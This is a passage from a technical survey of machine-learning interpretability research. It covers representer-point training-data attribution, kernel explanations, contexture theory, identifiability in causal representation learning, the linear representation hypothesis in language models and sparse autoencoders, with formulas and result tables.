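The next criticism came from inside the group. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly, Ravikumar and colleagues argued that last-layer methods suffer from cancellation. Nearly all examples use the last layer's weights in similar ways, so they push those weights hard in opposite directions and mostly cancel each other out. Most examples then get a large score, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. The researchers measured cancellation by dividing the total length of all the examples' gradients by the distance the weights moved.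 In a small news classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last.

Their remedy starts from TracIn, an existing method that takes the inner product of a training example's gradient with the test input's gradient at each checkpoint saved during training, then adds up the results. They applied it to the word embeddings, the first layer of the model, which turns each word into a vector. In the main test, they removed 10 to 100 of 50,000 online comments from the training data, retrained a small BERT model ten times for each setting, and repeated this for 40 test comments. Removing the comments that representer points ranked as most harmful raised the score of the correct class by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.149 for the word-embedding method and 0.063 for a crude measure based on word overlap.

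Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disputed this explanation. In models of up to seven billion parameters, they found little or no correlation between a layer's cancellation and its usefulness for finding harmful training examples. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best. The last layer did poorly when they averaged its scores over the validation examples, but when each validation example voted on which training examples to remove, TracIn on the last layer of Mistral 7B rose from twelfth place to joint first. They removed 30% of the data to improve overall accuracy, whereas the 2022 paper removed a few examples to change one prediction. Still, the result suggests that the last layer performs poorly partly because of how researchers combine its scores.

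### Other penalties and other kernels

Tsai extended the method in two directions. The first was to penalties other than L2. An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, sets many of a linear model's weights $\theta_j$ to exactly zero, which is useful when there are more features than examples. The classical representer theorem does not cover it. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, proved a version that does. For training example $x_i$ and test input $x$, the contribution is

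$$\alpha_i \sum_j |\theta_j|\, x_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{\ell'}{\lambda n}.$$

If two documents share a word that the model ignores, that word no longer counts toward their similarity. The proof relies on a theory of structured penalties that Ravikumar developed with Sahand Negahban and his Berkeley mentors, Wainwright and Yu. Cho-Jui Hsieh, from the Texas group, also co-wrote the paper.

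Tsai, Zhang and colleagues tested the L1 version on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts with over a million features. Removing the 1% to 5% of posts that it ranked as most supportive of a prediction lowered the prediction's score by 3.73 on average, compared with 2.47 for posts chosen by the L2 formula and 2.58 for those chosen by influence functions. The L1 version scored all the posts in 61 milliseconds, while influence functions took 2.7 seconds.

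The theorem also covers the low-rank models used in many recommender systems, where it splits a predicted rating into contributions from the user's past ratings. One model predicted that a user would give *Star Trek VI* 3.89 out of 5. The user's top rating for *Star Trek IV* raised the prediction, and a 3 for *Men in Black* lowered it.

The second direction was to change the kernel. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) began with conditions that an explanation should satisfy. One is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. Another is that if two examples each affect their own predictions and the first has no effect on the second, the second should have no effect on the first. They proved that an explanation satisfies their five conditions exactly when each contribution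 has the form $\alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, where $\alpha_i$ is a weight for the training example and $K$ is a kernel. A sixth condition, that the contributions add up to the prediction, holds only approximately if the kernel cannot reproduce the model.

The 2018 method is the special case in which the kernel compares last-layer features. Influence functions also fit the form, with a kernel that compares gradients weighted by the inverse Hessian, and TracIn uses a different gradient kernel at each checkpoint. The theorem does not determine which kernel is best, so researchers have to compare them experimentally.

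The experiments used small three-layer networks. Each number in the table is the average rise in a prediction's score after removing the training examples that a method ranks as most harmful to that prediction, so higher is better. "Tracked" weights are the sum of an example's loss derivatives from each time it is used in training, instead of a single derivative measured at the end.

| Dataset | Representer points | Influence functions | TracIn | Last-layer kernel, tracked | Gradient kernel, tracked |
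|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.51 | 2.56 | 4.20 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Toxicity | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.59 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| AG News | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.56 |

The original representer points rank last or second to last in every row. But tracking the weights greatly improves the results even with the last-layer kernel, from 0.37 to 1.34 on the toxicity data, so much of the weakness came from the weights. By the end of training, the model fits most examples well, and their loss derivatives carry little information about what the model learned from them.

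### Where the approach stands in 2026

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still lists representer point selection among four representative gradient-based methods. Comparisons on language models mostly test a simpler related method, which measures the similarity of last-layer representations and leaves out the representer value. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) classes this simpler method as a low-compute baseline that does not estimate a training example's effect on the model.

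The similarity measure also does badly in a controlled test. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model made-up facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. Similarity of final representations was weak in every setting, while BM25, a standard word-matching formula from search engines, did well throughout. Gradient methods also did poorly. One of them, TRAK, recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but below 10% when there were 50.

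Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss, which multiplies each word's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. A fact the model has learned well therefore produces almost no gradient. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues did not test representer points, but with this loss their weights contain the same factor, so representer points would probably have the same problem in a large language model.

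### Explicit criteria for explanations

For explanations that score a model's input features instead of its training examples, the group likewise stated a criterion and then found the explanation that best meets it. Yeh, Suggala, Ravikumar and colleagues (2019) defined infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. If $\phi$ is the vector of feature scores for a model $f$ at input $x$, and $I$ is a random change to the input, infidelity is the average of $\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2$. For example, a score of 2 for a feature implies that lowering the feature by 1 should lower the output by 2. If the output drops by 3, the squared error is 1. The result depends on which random changes the user chooses. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar published in 2023, scores groups of features as well as single ones. It picks the scores whose sums best match the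 model's output over all subsets of the features, weighting the subsets so that the scores obey the fairness rules behind the Shapley value. Outside the group, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, Captum, has a function for infidelity, and the open-source library shapiq computes Faith-Shap.

### From training examples to a kernel's leading functions

All these methods start with a trained model and look for a kernel that explains it. Zhai, whose work on reweighting had concluded that better pretraining was needed, asked what kernel pretraining itself uses. Zhai's answer, the contexture theory, appeared in 2025 in the thesis and in *Contextures: Representations from Contexts*, a paper with Tsai, Burak Varıcı, Kolter, Ravikumar and others.

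Pretraining pairs each input $x$ with a context $a$, such as a label or a masked copy of the text. These pairs define a kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \int \frac{P(a\mid x)\,P(a\mid x')}{P(a)}\,da,$$

which is large when $x$ and $x'$ tend to occur with the same contexts. Like a matrix, this kernel has eigenvectors, except that here they are functions of the input:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_j \mu_j\,\psi_j(x)\,\psi_j(x'), \qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$$

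The functions $\psi_j$ with the largest eigenvalues $\mu_j$ are the properties of the input that its context reveals best. Zhai and colleagues proved that many supervised and self-supervised training methods, at their optimum, learn the top $d$ of these functions, where $d$ is the dimension of the representation. They also proved that this representation is the best for tasks that suit the context. Once a model is large enough to capture these functions, making it larger helps little, and further progress requires better contexts.

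In general these methods recover only the span of the functions, meaning all their weighted sums. For example, suppose each review is of a film or a restaurant and is either favourable or unfavourable, with all four combinations equally common. Let the kernel be 1.9 for two reviews that match in both subject and verdict, 1.3 if only the subject matches, 0.7 if only the verdict matches and 0.1 if neither does. Apart from a constant, the leading functions are the subject ($+1$ for films, $-1$ for restaurants), with eigenvalue 0.6, and the verdict ($+1$ for favourable, $-1$ for unfavourable), with eigenvalue 0.3.

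An encoder could output these two functions, or their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. A linear probe does equally well with either pair because it can undo the mixing. But someone who wants to shorten the representation to one coordinate should keep the subject, and neither mixed coordinate gives the subject alone. The first is positive for favourable film reviews, negative for unfavourable restaurant reviews and zero for the rest. One also cannot tell from the span that the subject is twice as prominent in the kernel as the verdict. The rotated Gaussian variables in the earlier example have the same ambiguity.

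*Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Tsai, Ravikumar and colleagues, October 2025) gives a general recipe for recovering a kernel's individual eigenfunctions in order of eigenvalue. One way to enforce the order is to require the first coordinate to be the best one-function approximation of the kernel, the first two together to be the best two-function approximation, and so on. The first requirement rules out a first coordinate that mixes several eigenfunctions. In experiments on images, the eigenvalues were useful for deciding which features to keep when shortening a representation. The method needs the eigenvalues to differ, since two functions with equal eigenvalues can be mixed freely without changing the kernel. It also doesn't guarantee that a recovered function matches a human concept, which is a separate question of identifiability.

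The representer theorem and this spectral analysis both use kernels, but they break up different things. The theorem takes one trained predictor and divides its output among $n$ training examples, with weights that depend on their labels. The spectral analysis divides the kernel itself into functions, before there is any particular task. If a predictor uses the kernel $k$, substituting the second expansion into the first connects the two:

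$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) = \sum_j c_j\,\psi_j(x), \qquad c_j = \mu_j\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\psi_j(x_i).$$

The left side attributes a prediction to training examples, and the right side attributes it to properties of the input. In the review example, the left side would list the past reviews behind a prediction, and the right side would show how much of the prediction came from the review's subject and how much from its verdict.

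## Identifiability: when hidden concepts can be recovered

The ordered eigenfunctions described above need not correspond to anything that caused the data. Ravikumar and Bryon Aragam have studied the recovery of hidden causes. They had already worked on an easier problem, in which all the variables are visible and the goal is to learn a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Their NOTEARS method (2018), developed with Xun Zheng and Eric Xing, replaced a search through possible graphs with a smooth penalty that is zero exactly when the arrows form no loops. DAGMA (2022), developed with Kevin Bello, uses a different penalty to rule out loops.

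### Hidden causes and interventions

In causal representation learning the variables are hidden too, so the learner has to find both them and the graph. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proved that this is possible under certain conditions. Buchholz and Rajendran wrote it with colleagues including Rosenfeld, Aragam, Bernhard Schölkopf and Ravikumar. In their model, each of $d$ hidden variables is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise. The observer sees only $X = f(Z)$, where $Z$ is the vector of hidden variables and $f$ can be any differentiable function that maps different hidden states to different observations.

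As the rotation example showed, ordinary data cannot determine such a model. The extra information comes from interventions, each of which changes how one hidden variable arises. In biology, for example, an experimenter might switch off a gene. The theorem requires an ordinary dataset and, for each hidden variable, at least one dataset collected under an intervention on that variable. The observer does not have to know which variable each intervention changed, or see the same item before and after.

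Two variables are enough to show why this works. Let formality be $Z_1 = \varepsilon_1$ and mood be $Z_2 = Z_1 + \varepsilon_2$, with noise of variance 1. One intervention doubles the standard deviation of $Z_1$, and another cuts the arrow, so that $Z_2 = \varepsilon_2$. For each text, compare its probability density in a changed dataset with its density in the ordinary one. The function $f$ distorts both densities equally and cancels out, which leaves the log-odds

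$$L_1 = \tfrac38 z_1^2 - \log 2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12 z_1^2 - z_1 z_2.$$

A classifier trained to tell the datasets apart estimates these quantities from the texts alone. The first quantity gives $z_1$ up to sign, and the second then gives $z_2$. The first depends on one variable and the second on two, which shows the direction of the arrow.

When every intervention cuts all the arrows into its target, the data determine the hidden variables, the graph and the targets up to relabelling and scale. Weaker interventions, which change the strength of the arrows without cutting them, reveal only which variables lie upstream of which. Both results require at least $d$ interventions. The earlier critique of invariant risk minimisation, which Rosenfeld also co-wrote, had likewise depended on the number of environments. Buchholz and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that the theorem fails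 if the noise can have any distribution.

Their practical method trains a neural network as the classifier and uses the NOTEARS penalty to keep loops out of the graph. The table gives the average correlation between each true hidden variable and its estimate, where 1 is perfect. The comparison methods are a variational autoencoder (a standard network for learning hidden variables) and an earlier algorithm that assumes a linear $f$. In the image data, the hidden variables are the coordinates of balls.

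| Data | Hidden variables | New method | Variational autoencoder | Linear algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 observed dimensions | 5 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic, 100 observed dimensions | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Images, 2 balls | 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 | – |
| Images, 5 balls | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | – |
| Images, 10 balls | 20 | 0.89 | 0.22 | – |

A unique answer can still be hard to find. In another test, $f$ was linear, and each intervention cut the arrows into its target and changed the target's variance but did not shift its mean. The nonlinear network scored 0.05, while a linear version of the same method scored 0.90. The theorem covers this case, but training often gets stuck when the interventions do not shift the means.

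### From all hidden variables to chosen concepts

Even a perfectly recovered variable may mean nothing to a person. Aragam himself makes this objection in a review with the statistician Gemma Moran, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). Their example is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. There is also no formal definition of "meaningful", since even "size" can refer to an object, a file or a population. Their remedy is to use labels or other information that reflects what people care about. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests a different standard, which is whether all the best solutions to a learning problem share the properties one wants, rather than whether they match some "true" hidden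 variables.

Intervening on every hidden variable is also impractical when there are thousands of them. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* by recovering only chosen concepts. They define a concept as a linear map $A$ on the hidden space, and an input with hidden variables $Z$ has the concept at value $b$ if $AZ = b$. The simplest concept is a single direction $a$. If $a$ represents size, all images of objects of size $b$ satisfy $a\cdot Z = b$. A concept such as "small and dark red" combines several directions.

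The data consist of one ordinary dataset and several filtered ones, for instance a collection from which someone has kept only the images of large objects. Filtering is imprecise, so the model gives each hidden point $z$ a density proportional to

$$p(z)\, e^{-(a\cdot z - b)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $p$ is the density in the ordinary data and $\sigma$ measures how loose the filter is. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and two filtered datasets have $b = 3$ and $b = 1$. Writing $u = a\cdot z$ for the size, the log-odds between them are

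$$-\tfrac12(u-3)^2 + \tfrac12(u-1)^2 = 2u - 4,$$

plus a constant. The unknown $p$ has cancelled out, so it can have any shape. A classifier that separates the two datasets therefore measures size, up to scale and shift, even if $f$ is very complicated.

Learning $n$ such directions typically requires $n+2$ datasets, counting the ordinary one. The filters have to be varied enough that, for any two concepts, some dataset filters for the first and not the second. The learner does not need to know which concepts each filter used. The theorem then guarantees that the learner can recover every concept's value for every input, up to relabelling, scale and shift, but it leaves the rest of the hidden space undetermined. Seven datasets would be enough to learn five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, whereas earlier approaches needed about 1,000 datasets.

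In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the average correlation with the true values was between 0.86 and 0.98. These scores warrant some caution because *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every identifiability metric fails in at least one common evaluation setting.

Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. An existing technique, inference-time intervention, takes the average difference between the model's representations of true and false answers and adds that vector to its internal activity. According to the concept model, averaging helps because differences unrelated to truth cancel out across varied questions. The new version gives more weight to example questions that resemble the current one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with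 28.8% for the existing technique. It also changed the model's other predictions more than the existing technique did. The experiment assumes that LLaMA already represents truth as a direction, so it does not test the identifiability theorem.

### Why language models might encode concepts as directions

That assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Victor Veitch had helped make it precise with Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe. They defined a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their work as separating three claims: that the differences within all the pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park, Choe and Veitch showed that a suitable inner product, the operation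 that defines lengths and angles, unifies the three.

The choice of inner product matters because training does not determine one. A language model's predictions depend only on the products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is a vector for the context $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector for the possible next word $y$. Doubling the first coordinate of every $f(x)$ and halving the first coordinate of every $g(y)$ changes the angles between word vectors without changing any predictions.

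Veitch then worked with Ravikumar and his collaborators on where linear representations come from. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models language with a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. Each next word corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, while the context fixes some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen".

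The first part of their explanation concerns the softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

In the ratio of two words' probabilities the denominator cancels, so

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right odds. Then the ratio is the same for every context that leaves gender open, and "man" and "woman" have that same ratio. The two difference vectors therefore have the same inner product with each of those context vectors, so they agree in every direction the context vectors span. Independence is a strong assumption, and this argument does not constrain the difference vectors in the remaining directions.

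The second part comes from gradient descent. When the context settles the gender, one of the two words should have a probability of zero. A softmax never quite reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Suppose the vectors for a male and a female context are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the difference vectors of two word pairs start at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Only the first coordinate affects the predictions, so gradient descent increases it and doesn't change the second. The cosine between the two difference vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, starts at $-1$, rises to 0.8 when the first coordinate reaches 3, and is 0.98 when it reaches 10.

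This tendency of an algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well is called implicit bias. In Zhai's theorem, the same drift towards a max-margin solution made reweighting ineffective. Jiang and colleagues proved that this drift aligns the difference vectors in a simplified part of the training problem. If the context vectors are also trained, from suitable starting points, they align with the word vectors for the same concept.

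In simulations with three to seven concepts linked by random causal graphs, the average cosine for a single concept was at least 0.97, so linear structure appeared even though the concepts were not independent. For LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers compared directions between sentences in two languages with word-pair directions for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish sentence direction aligned best with word-pair directions for similar concepts, as the theory predicts. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, which the researchers attribute partly to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension.

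Directions for different concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). The theory predicts this for unrelated concepts, but it also happened in the simulations with related concepts. Later critics of Park's work pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too. Orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated two concepts.

### Curved concepts and middle layers

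Some concepts do not fit on a line. If the days of the week were placed in order on a line, Monday and Sunday would be the furthest apart, although they are consecutive days. The survey by Lee and colleagues cites work that found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in several models doing two-digit addition. Jiang's theory covers only concepts with two values, so it does not apply to these cases. Rajendran's definition allows concepts with several dimensions, so it could capture the plane that contains a circle, but it would not describe the circle itself.

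These findings refute the claim that models represent every concept as a direction, but not the weaker claim that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues consider the weaker claim too vague to test, and propose that each claim specify the model, layer, concept and data. A probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

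A more serious problem for the theory is that Jiang's proof concerns the vector that goes into the softmax, which comes from the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The theory therefore does not explain much of the evidence cited for the hypothesis. In 2025, Park and colleagues extended their framework to hierarchies such as mammals and animals, without needing opposite word pairs, but the extension also covers only the last layer. Another possible explanation for the linear structure is word frequency. One study found linear relations for facts whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and chief executives.

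### Sparse autoencoders as statistical models

All the methods described so far start with chosen concepts or with information about interventions. Researchers who have neither often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce very different features. An intervention on a feature from one run may then have no counterpart in the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that features can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable.

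Chandler Squires proved the linear case of the interventions theorem. His later paper with Ravikumar, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), treats recovering hidden concepts as a problem of identifying a statistical model. The model combines a distribution of hidden concepts with a mixing process that turns them into the network's activity, possibly with noise. An autoencoder's design amounts to assumptions about both.

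Their intersection theorem gives two conditions that any recoding of the concepts, such as a rotation, must meet to go undetected. The recoded concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about the distribution, and the mixing process that compensates for the recoding must still satisfy the assumptions about mixing. If only harmless recodings, such as relabelling, meet both conditions, the model is identifiable.

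With linear mixing, for example, any invertible linear recoding satisfies the mixing condition. If the concepts must also be independent and non-Gaussian with variance 1, only swaps and sign flips remain, as in the earlier example of formality and mood. Proofs that used to need separate arguments thus reduce to finding the recodings that satisfy both conditions.

For sparse autoencoders, the mixing is linear and at most $s$ concepts are active at a time. If $s = 1$, the data lie on lines through the origin, one for each concept, so the concepts' directions can be recovered unless two of them coincide. For larger $s$, the concepts are unique up to relabelling and scale if any $2s$ of their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The framework rederives this classic result. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition, so they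 lack the guarantee, but a user can check for identifiability after training.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the exact distribution of the network's activity, which would take unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many examples are enough for two runs to agree. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) notes that much work on causal representations also focuses on the unlimited-data case. The theorem also requires its assumptions to hold. If some concepts form circles, a model with one direction per concept is wrong, and Squires and Ravikumar leave analyzing wrong models as an open problem.

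An experiment from outside the group suggests that identifying concepts uniquely may not be enough to control them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2023 interventions theorem among the results of causal representation learning, applied that field's evaluation methods to language models. The experiment used artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most autoencoder features responded to one concept, but fully capturing a concept usually took about ten features.

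The researchers then steered each concept by setting its best-matching feature to five times its normal maximum. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the combined effects on the others. The average ratio was below 1 for all three types of autoencoder they compared. One type, which learns from differences between paired inputs, has an identifiability guarantee, but its average ratio in Gemma was only about 0.37. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects were not due to interactions between features.

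The experiment used only four concepts and artificial sentences, so it cannot show how common such side effects are in ordinary use. A plausible reason for them is that later layers can use one feature for several purposes. The identifiability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern how concepts give rise to a representation.
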